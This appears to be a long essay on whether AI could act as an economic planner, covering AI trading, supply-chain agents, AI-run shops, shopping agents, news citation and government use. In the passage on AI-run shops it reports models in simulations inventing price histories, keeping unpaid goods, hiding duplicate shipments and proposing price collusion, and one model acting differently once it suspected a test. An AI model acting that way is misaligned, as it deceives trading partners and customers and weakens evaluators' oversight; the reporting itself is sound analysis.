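Brunnermeier expects markets to become less stable if people can't understand why AI traders buy and sell. An investor who sees a price fall will normally buy if she thinks the sellers have overreacted. If she can't tell whether AI traders have discovered bad news or are merely reacting to one another, buying is much riskier, and she may stay out. The market then has fewer of the buyers who usually stop a fall. Central banks, which study bond prices to learn what investors expect, also learn less from them.

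Prices would still guide some decisions. If tin became expensive, a canner could switch to glass jars without knowing who had bid the price up. The price would be less useful to someone deciding whether to open a new tin mine, because the mine would take years to build and she would need to know whether the high price would last.

Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative worst case, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. There is also some evidence against the worst case. Ross and colleagues could explain the ranking of their three AI traders by a single number, which measured how strongly each one reacted to a gap. A model's trading may be much easier to understand than the calculations behind it, at least in a simple market.

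His main proposal is to divide markets in two. One venue would handle fast trading dominated by AI, and the other would be slower and simpler, for people. If AI trading broke down, people could continue in the slower venue, and regulators could temporarily let essential business move there. The slower venue would also keep human traders in practice. He argues that without such a fallback, a kill switch for AI trading is largely an illusion, because algorithms supply most of the offers to buy and sell. Switching them off in a crisis would leave many investors unable to trade, including those who needed to protect themselves against further losses.

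Dividing a market into a human venue and an AI venue makes trading more expensive every day, because each venue has fewer buyers and sellers. The boundary would also be hard to police, since a trader in the human venue could ask a model what to do and type in the order herself. The human venue would still work if the AI systems in the other one failed, but its prices might reflect the same opinion as the AI venue's.

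Requiring a person to approve large trades has a similar weakness. People stop reading the requests if there are too many, and they blindly approve trades they can't understand. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, call the model's own explanation weak evidence, because the reasons a model gives can differ from what actually led to the trade. They found no study of trading agents that recorded everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision. American regulators replaced their main guidance on financial models in April, but the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

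In its November assessment, the Bank of England focuses on more familiar failures, namely cyberattacks and breakdowns. It finds that more sophisticated AI agents are making these a greater threat to financial stability, and that shared technologies and providers are tying institutions more closely together. It also says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Even so, it judges that the British financial system has been resilient.

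Brunnermeier suggests a stress test for this kind of dependence. Central banks would assume that a widely used model had failed, been compromised or been withdrawn, and check whether banks could keep running by moving to a rival model or an older version. This would be a good test of whether banks can switch models, but it wouldn't detect a shared misjudgement, because a model can run normally while giving every bank the same wrong answer.

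### Prices that rest on fewer judgements

Financial markets would keep producing prices even if AI models made most of the trades. AI traders would still trade with separate owners who gain or lose their own money, and a fund that found a mispriced share would profit from trades that correct the price. There might be more trading than ever, and prices might be more accurate in ordinary times, as they were in Ross and colleagues' market before the misleading comments appeared.

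A market can be active even when few independent judgements lie behind its prices. A thousand funds that all take their estimate of a company's value from three models can still trade with one another all day, because they have different amounts of cash, different customers and different dates on which they need the money. The market would look healthy to a regulator who checked the volume of trading or the cost of a trade. The small number of judgements behind the price would become visible only when the models were wrong together.

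Share markets have some protection against this. If the models undervalue a company, an investor who disagrees can buy its shares and profit when the price corrects. The more money people invest according to the models, the more there is to gain from noticing their mistakes, so independent research should always be profitable for somebody. But that investor needs enough capital to wait, because the price may fall further before it recovers.

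Bank loans have much less protection. Suppose the canning firm's true chance of failing is 4%, but its bank's model estimates 8%. If the bank never makes the loan, nobody else can buy a share in it. Another bank could profitably lend at 11%, but only if it examined the firm itself, which may cost more than one small loan earns. If the other banks use similar models, the owner will get several quotes of about 14%. These are still market prices, and their close agreement will look to him like the result of competition.

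## Logistics and purchasing

The strongest existing case for planning comes from large companies. In a supermarket chain, someone at headquarters or a program decides which stores get each pallet of soup, instead of auctioning the pallets among the stores. Goods move through the company by instruction, as they would in a planned economy, and the shelves are usually full.

### Planning inside the firm

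In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies moved decisions about baking from its shops to a computer system at headquarters. The system used live figures to forecast how many customers each shop would get. It sent the manager instructions on when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

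Walmart centralised decisions about a much wider range of products. From 1987, a private satellite network linked every store to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see each item's sales as they happened. By 1991 the company had added Retail Link, which generated a separate replenishment order for each store and gave suppliers the same live data. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock and how much, and negotiated directly with manufacturers.

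*DeepFleet* (2025) describes a set of models that Amazon trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of its warehouse robots, which don't bid against each other for space in an aisle. When Amazon announced DeepFleet, it said the models would make the robots' travel 10% more efficient, but the paper instead measures how well they predict the robots' movements. Amazon calls them foundation models, but they do one job for one company, so they don't lead rival companies to make similar decisions in their warehouses.

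In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that Walmart already does what Mises and Hayek thought impossible. It plans on the scale of a national economy, and its stores and warehouses don't trade with one another. They contrast it with Sears, whose chairman, Eddie Lampert, split the company into dozens of units that competed for resources. The units fought one another, and Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. (Sears had been losing customers to Walmart for years, so the internal market was probably not the only cause.)

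The usual reply draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, bargain and write a contract, and it is sometimes cheaper for a manager to give an order. Coase expected a firm to grow until organising one more transaction internally cost as much as buying from outside.

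A firm can compare the cost of a delivery with its value only because it trades in outside markets. Suppose Walmart could send a half-empty truck to a remote store. The diesel, driver and truck would cost $900, and the goods would sell for $700 more than Walmart paid for them, so the trip would lose money. These figures come from trades with separate owners who could have refused. A company that gets enough of these calculations wrong goes bankrupt, and its rivals take over its customers. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices and no rivals. Walmart is therefore good evidence that one organisation can direct an enormous flow of goods, but poor evidence that it could work out by itself what they are worth.

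### The beer game

Retail Link helps with a problem in supply chains, where a small change in sales can cause larger and larger changes in orders from one firm to the next. Suppose a shop sells 10 crates of beer a week and keeps two weeks' stock. One week it sells 12. The manager expects this to continue, so she orders 12 crates to replace what she sold and 4 more to raise her stock from 20 to 24. The wholesaler, who sees only that her order has jumped from 10 to 16, follows the same rule and orders 28. The distributor then orders 64, and the brewery starts brewing 172.

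Economists call this the bullwhip effect. If every firm could see that customers were buying 12 crates, each would add only 4 crates to the order it received, and the brewery would brew 28. Sharing that sales figure removes most of the problem, even though four separate owners still make the decisions.

Business schools teach this with the beer distribution game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks to arrive. The players try to minimise the cost of storing beer and of delivering it late.

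In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. Older models had roughly twice the students' costs. Newer models had lower costs than the students even without special help, by 33% for GPT-5 mini and 77% for Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. Spending limits and better information raised the best reduction to 80%. Earlier research found that experienced managers do about as well as students in this game, so this early failure has been overcome.

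Costs varied widely between identical games. GPT-5 mini's average cost over 30 games was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Orders varied more from game to game further up the supply chain and in later weeks, even with the same customers and instructions. Taking the most common answer out of 10 or even 100 didn't help, because the models kept making the same kinds of mistake, such as overlooking beer already on its way.

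Long and colleagues also tested a central coordinator that passed on information but made no decisions. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7% to 38%. When the coordinator added five weeks of history and an analysis of it, the more advanced models did worse than with that week's figure alone.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) tested agents built on three models in a supply chain, both under normal conditions and with a fire at a supplier. The agents met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but the chain scored lower than it did under simple scripted rules in five of the six combinations of model and condition. The agents tended to run down their stock and then reorder in bulk, although ordering in bulk saved nothing. One retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. A firm that wants steady deliveries may do better with simple scripted rules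 than with a foundation model.

People make similar mistakes. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which human players knew the pattern of customer demand, had no reason to order in batches and faced constant prices, yet the bullwhip effect remained. It also cites evidence that AI agents can reduce the effect by negotiating with one another, which again doesn't require a single planner.

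### Shops run by AI agents

Running a shop involves finding suppliers and setting prices as well as ordering stock. In an early test, Andon Labs, which lets AI agents run businesses and studies the results, had an agent run a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices. The agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reported. Journalists also persuaded it to give away its stock.

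Newer models avoid that kind of collapse in simulation. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though no one has achieved this.

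More capable models don't always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised that it was being tested, suspected that customers' complaints and a supplier's closure were part of the test, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a real machine.

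Some of the profits in these simulations came from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. These three models didn't collude, but an earlier group tried to. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

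AI agents have done worse at running real shops. An agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since the spring, with human baristas. It arranged electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, which no longer contained its earlier orders.

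Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. The new model checked the stock down to the box, but most of the menu was still unavailable during a visit in June described in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The café had lost 93.8% of its initial 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

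Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco started with $100,000 and a three-year lease. Its AI agent hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In August the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

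The losses are weak evidence about how AI compares with people, because many new cafés and boutiques run by people also lose money, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. The specific mistakes are better evidence, since an experienced café manager would be unlikely to order thousands of gloves for a handful of staff.

### What AI shoppers buy

AI agents can also buy products for consumers. If they all bought the same ones, they would decide which factories got orders, even though every shopper remained free to choose.

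Allouah and colleagues showed three AI models pages of eight products and asked them to pick one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. If everyone shopped through Claude Sonnet 4 and then switched to GPT-4.1, Fitbit would lose more than 40% of that watch's sales, even if the watch and its price stayed the same. The models never chose some brands of stapler. All three models are now more than a year old.

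The researchers then shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and labels. They fitted a formula in which the chance that a model chooses product j is

P(j) = e^(Uⱼ) / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

Here U is a score that adds up the effects of price, rating, position and so on. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to U. This multiplies its odds by e^1.224, or 3.4, so a product that Claude would have chosen 10% of the time rises to about 27%. The same calculation gives these figures for other changes:

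| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| 0.1 more stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The website controls the first two changes, so whoever arranges the page and awards the badges has much of the power over what AI shoppers buy. Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page. Developers also have some of this power, perhaps unintentionally. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

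Buecheler and colleagues found in October that newer shopping agents still strongly favoured whichever option came first, and that different models responded to sellers' promotional text in partly similar ways. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) is weaker evidence of position effects, because its simulation assumes that they are large.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, gave sellers agents as well. In one simulated market, 100 customers' agents looked for meals among 300 restaurants, asked the restaurants' agents about prices and facilities, and placed orders. A customer gained the value of the meal minus its price, but only if the restaurant met every requirement. When the search showed each customer's agent the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total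 gain for customers.

Agents did worse with realistic searches, and worse still when those searches returned more results. When an agent received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a restaurant as a better offer. Such a market would reward restaurants more for replying quickly than for cooking well. A marketplace could reduce this problem by holding all offers until a deadline.

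### Locked doors and rival carriers

Within the company, Walmart meets two of the three conditions for a planner, because a single system generates the orders and staff carry them out by default. It doesn't meet the third, because suppliers can sell to other chains and shoppers can go to other stores. Andon Labs' café doesn't meet the third condition either, because the company changed the AI model without closing the café.

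Shopping agents are harder to classify because a shopper can change agents in minutes, but a stapler maker can't choose which model its customers use. If the popular models all ignore its staplers, it has no other way to reach the shoppers who rely on them. At present the models differ enough that many sellers ignored by one can still sell through another, as the Fitbit results show.

Physical goods also limit what any central model can control. A better forecast doesn't shorten a two-week voyage, so goods ordered by mistake keep arriving after someone has noticed the error. Local people can often help in the meantime, for example by borrowing bread from the café next door, and they deal with faults that no plan anticipated. Mona once booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Even if a planner recorded every door code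 in Stockholm, somebody would still have to notice when a lock jammed.

Rival carriers can correct larger mistakes. Suppose a stop at the canning town costs a shipping line $40,000 and each container brings in $500, so the line needs 80 containers to break even. The line cancels the stop because its model forecasts 60 containers when the town really has 90. A rival with a better forecast could send a ship and make $5,000. If the rivals use the same model, none of them will come, and some canners will move or close until the town really has only 60 containers.

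While there are still 90 containers, the remaining canners can jointly guarantee a carrier payment for 80, which removes the carrier's risk whatever the model forecasts. Borrowers who have been refused a loan usually have no similar option. The guarantee only works if somebody at the carrier has the authority to accept it and overrule the route plan.

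## News and information

The canners can offer a carrier that guarantee only if they learn in time that the ship is about to stop calling at the port. A news service ranked the story near the bottom for readers in the port town, so few people read it. News services allocate attention, which is scarce because people have limited time to read and watch. Attention also brings news sites income, since a visit earns advertising money and sometimes leads to a subscription.

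Suppose an investigation costs a newspaper $6,000 and each visit earns it 2 cents. If a search engine sends 350,000 readers, the paper earns $7,000, enough to fund another investigation. If the search engine instead displays its own summary and 38% of those readers no longer click through, the paper earns $4,340 and loses money. The summary is still good because the paper has already done the reporting, but the paper may not be able to afford another investigation for the search engine to summarise.

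### How an assistant chooses the news

To answer a question about the news, an AI assistant usually turns it into search queries, retrieves some pages, picks a few of them and writes an answer, often with links. Most mistakes happen before it starts writing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. In 71.5% of the errors, the chatbot had either found nothing useful or found a different article with different details. When it found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer.

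Editors, search engines and social media feeds also choose the news, and they were concentrated long before AI. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, grouped news websites by owner and found that the BBC gets 40% of the British news traffic in the data. In the 42 countries with the best data, the typical news market is as concentrated as one with 5.8 owners of equal size. But newspaper readers know whose front page they are reading, and search engines and feeds show links and posts that other people wrote. An AI assistant writes the story as well as choosing it, so its users may never see the outlet's own version.

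### Readers and lost traffic

AI chatbots are a long way from deciding what news most people read. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 10% of about 97,500 people surveyed in 48 markets said they used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Use did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, while 30% named social media and video networks, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

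AI summaries in search results are hard to avoid because Google shows them to people who only meant to search. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured their effect with a browser extension that hid the summaries from a random group of American users for two weeks. Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summaries clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people for whom they were hidden. A revision in June put the fall at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Hiding the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches.

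The experiment covered websites of every kind. News sites may lose less, because Google mostly leaves summaries out of searches for breaking news. Their traffic from Google search has still fallen, by 33% in the year to November 2025 and by 38% in the United States, according to data from more than 2,500 sites cited by the Reuters Institute. Publishers expect to lose another 43% over the next three years. AI probably doesn't explain all of the fall, because interest in news has also declined by 13 percentage points since 2021.

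Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the sources, about the same share as among people who use search engines for news (44%). A widely quoted figure of 4% is lower because it includes people who don't use chatbots for news. Carragher cites an estimate that people click only about one in twenty of the links in AI answers. Both figures could be right, since one answer may contain several links, but people may also exaggerate how often they check.

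### Which outlets get cited

If fewer people click, it matters more which outlets the assistants cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) studied more than 24,000 conversations from the spring of 2025. For OpenAI's models, the 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of news citations, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top 20 received 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Users showed no significant preference for answers with better or more politically balanced sources, so competition for users may do little to change which outlets the models cite.

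Carragher compared citations with traffic using the Herfindahl index. Suppose four outlets get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's news traffic, for an index of 3,000. If an assistant gives them 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% of its citations, the index is 3,900, or 1.3 times as high. These are the typical ratios for real systems:

| System | Counted by outlet | Counted by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
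| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google's AI summaries | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Some of this increase may be unavoidable, because each answer can cite only a few sources. If an assistant made ten citations from a pool of 100 equally popular outlets, its citations would score at least 1,000, even if it chose at random, while the outlets' traffic would score 100. The questions used to collect the data were also in English and mostly suited to American users.

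Carragher also calculated that the concentration of American news ownership would rise by 33.3% if all of Google's search traffic passed through its AI summaries and readers went to outlets in proportion to how often the summaries cited them. By comparison, Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery in October, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised it by 9.9%. The 33.3% figure is an extreme case, because nobody has shown that readers follow citations in this way. However, no media regulator reviews how an assistant picks its sources, although regulators do review mergers.

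The evidence conflicts on whether a second assistant would give a reader different sources. Carragher ranked each country's outlets by how often each assistant cited them. The correlation between assistants' rankings was 0.65, compared with about 0.26 if they had shared only a tendency to cite popular outlets. Yang, however, found that different companies' models cited quite different outlets, with similarity scores between 0.11 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yang's measure depends heavily on the few most-cited outlets, while Carragher's covers the whole list. Assistants may therefore cite much the same set of outlets but differ in which ones they cite most.

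Legal disputes help determine which outlets AI models cite most. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its articles. Suzgun and colleagues tested models on questions drawn entirely from BBC stories, and Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. An outlet that protects its work this way can disappear from the answers, and readers won't know it is missing.

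A government can gain from the opposite approach if its media are free and plentiful. When people asked questions in their own country's language, assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic, according to Carragher. Russia and China account for most of this difference, and the sample is small.

### Accuracy

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in October 2025, is one of the largest international tests of how assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Of all answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems and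 20% had major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

Suzgun and colleagues' results four months later look far better. The best four chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.6%. But each question was about a single fact and came with five possible answers, and the strongest chatbots scored 11 to 13 points lower without those options. The broadcasters' journalists had judged whole answers, including whether the cited sources supported them, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much assistants improved in between.

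The errors in Hindi are the most relevant to central planning. The chatbots were 79% accurate in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages, and those from all four companies tended to make similar mistakes. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10% to 12%, and chatbots answered from the English sources. A reader who compared two chatbots could easily have found that they agreed on the wrong number.

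### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Many choices in journalism have no single right answer, such as which angle to take on a factory closure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how varied models' answers are when many different ones would be acceptable. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had each model answer every request 50 times. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

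Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers paired at random scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs of answers are a poor comparison because they mostly respond to different requests. The software will rate two metaphors about time as similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. When the researchers compared answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's answers still showed some convergence, passing a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs.

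They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human sample to show whether people's answers would vary more.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared models with people on values. They showed 15,000 people in five countries several answers to everyday requests, some more religious or traditional and others more secular or individualistic. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers were nearly always on the secular and individualistic side and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

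The models could express other values when asked. Sets of four ordinary answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time, compared with 60% when the researchers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. Two newspapers that use the same model could therefore get different angles from it, but their editors would have to ask for them. None of these experiments tested news judgement directly.

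### Personal answers and false beliefs

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that personalised answers could reinforce what people already believe and divide public debate, though it adds that chatbots can also show people a wider range of views.

Fragmented audiences can still share errors. Suppose a dock worker and a banker in a port town both ask an assistant why a ship has stopped calling there. The dock worker gets a short, sympathetic answer and the banker gets one full of freight rates, but both are told that demand for shipping is falling. If that forecast is wrong, both are misinformed, and they have no common article to argue about. Researchers could look for this by asking an assistant the same question on behalf of many users and comparing the facts in the answers rather than the wording.

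There is good evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI model try to talk more than 2,000 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they each believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Ordinary assistants are less reliable when nobody has told them to look for a falsehood. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the worst chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. They also cite experiments in which methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

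### A press that can check the models

News matters to the rest of the economy because reporters can expose mistakes in lending, shipping or government. If the banks' models all overstate the risk of lending to canners, no rival lender will correct them, but a local reporter could. She could call ten canners, find that nearly all have repaid their loans for years, and ask a bank why it is refusing them. If she instead asks a model whether canners are risky, she may get a forecast similar to the bank's and drop the story. The bank and the newspaper would then seem to confirm each other, like the AI traders who all read the same comments.

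Local papers may be the most exposed to this. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that found AI had written at least part of about 9% of new articles. Papers rarely disclosed their use of AI, which was most common at small, local ones. These papers are also the most likely to notice that a canning town has lost its ship, and they have the least money to replace readers who no longer arrive from search engines.

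An article written with AI can still contain independent reporting. If a reporter has called her sources herself, letting a model tidy her prose does little harm, and a model could help her search thousands of court records for unpaid loans. The danger is greater when the model decides which stories are worth investigating or whether a claim is plausible. An editor could track the model's influence by asking it, before each investigation starts, what it expects the reporters to find, and recording how often they find something else.

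## Public policy and administration

A reporter who finds canning towns near the bottom of the ministry of industry's list of regions will want to know who put them there. That depends on how much of the work the ministry gave to a model. There are four levels of delegation:

- **Drafting:** An official picks the regions, and the model summarises applications or writes the announcement.
- **Forecasting:** The model estimates how many jobs each region will lose, and the official chooses how to respond.
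- **Recommending:** The model ranks the regions, and the official accepts the list or changes it.
- **Deciding:** The money follows the model's ranking unless someone intervenes.

A ministry can give an AI model more power over decisions without changing any rule. If an official accepts every list the model produces, the model is deciding in practice. Even a model that only drafts summaries has influence, since a minister who reads only the summary won't see what it left out.

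Software can make administrative decisions without advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme checked welfare payments by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and could get a bill for benefits they had been entitled to. Hundreds of thousands of people received such bills before the government conceded in court in 2019 that one of these debts was unlawful.

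### Announcements and actual decisions

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April it promised to move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026) describes such systems as capable of "autonomous decision-making and execution". ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes a more modest summary by the official Huda Al Hashimi, "Human leads, AI enables". In August, the project's strategic track was only starting, with a workshop for more than 100 officials.

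The UAE cabinet approved a full strategy in late November, along with FedAI, a platform on which ministries can share AI tools. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the government wants to train 80,000 employees, halve the time its operations take and improve the accuracy of its work by 90%. None of these targets measures how many decisions AI makes, so an agent that fills in a form and one that refuses a building permit could both help the government halve that time. Mira, an assistant for people using government services, won't be available until March 2027.

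The Emirates' plan for lawmaking is about a year older. AI would track how laws affect society and suggest changes, which officials expect to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70%, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. Under a government white paper described by Pinsent Masons, AI would also find conflicts between laws and draft new ones for people to review. The plan combines drafting, forecasting and recommending, and Al Ahdal calls human lawmakers the "sovereign editors". The extra speed is a clear gain if it comes from finding contradictory clauses faster, but not if it comes from hearing fewer objections.

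Albania's best-known AI system, Diella, has less decision-making power than its title of minister suggests. Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed the chatbot, built with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, in 2025. He said that responsibility for awarding public contracts would pass to it "step-by-step", Firstpost reported. But the government's Media and Information Agency reported this autumn, when Rama presented a new procurement system, that humans would still make the decisions and that work on building the system was about to start. Officials are preparing Diella to help write specifications, set price ceilings and assess bids. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to the agency.

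*AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes how the Albanian government uses AI in drafting, to translate Albanian laws and align them with EU law.

Diella may not remove the opportunities for corruption that Rama has in mind. Prosecutors are investigating whether senior officials at the agency that developed it rigged other contracts, though nobody had been indicted by August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). If a corrupt official writes a specification that only one company can meet, even a model that assesses the bids perfectly will choose that company. If Rama is right that purchases without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, Albania made that progress before any AI minister could award a contract.

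AI assistants for civil servants are much further along, but they mostly draft text. In a trial reported by Britain's Government Digital Service in June 2025, 20,000 officials using Microsoft's Copilot estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Both trials used models that are now outdated.

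In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. They format documents and route residents' complaints to departments, and the district assigns each one a human "guardian" who is responsible for it. Routing a complaint is a real but small decision, while the Communist Party's leadership and the state planning agency set the targets in China's five-year plan.

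In the United States, a model came closer to making an important decision. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that DOGE, the cost-cutting project started by Elon Musk, had used AI to flag contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued some small contracts at $34 million. It flagged about 2,000 contracts, and the department cancelled at least two dozen of them. Officials said people reviewed the list, so formally the model only made recommendations. But a reviewer in a hurry might never look at a contract that the model had wrongly left off.

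### Taxes designed by AI

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) let an AI planner set taxes in a simulated economy where workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The workers learned by trial and error how to earn more, while the planner learned which rates to set, aiming to maximise total output multiplied by a measure of equality. An early version of the planner scored 16% higher than a tax based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

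When people played a simpler version of the game, the AI's tax scored about the same as Saez's, but it did better on a measure that gave poorer players more weight. The researchers chose to calculate the score by multiplication, and another formula could have favoured different taxes.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 language models as simulated workers, each playing a person drawn from US census statistics. Another model proposed tax rates and revised them based on how the workers responded. Its taxes produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula for optimal income taxes, and periodic votes by the workers raised welfare further.

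Such results are only as good as the simulated workers. Suppose a flat tax at rate t reduces the income people earn in proportion to (1 − t)ᵉ, where e measures how strongly they respond. The tax then raises revenue in proportion to

t × (1 − t)ᵉ

which is highest when t = 1/(1 + e). If the simulated workers have an e of 0.25, the planner will find that a rate of 80% raises the most. If real people have an e of 1, the best rate is 50%, and a rate of 80% raises 36% less than that. The planner would have optimised correctly for people who don't exist.

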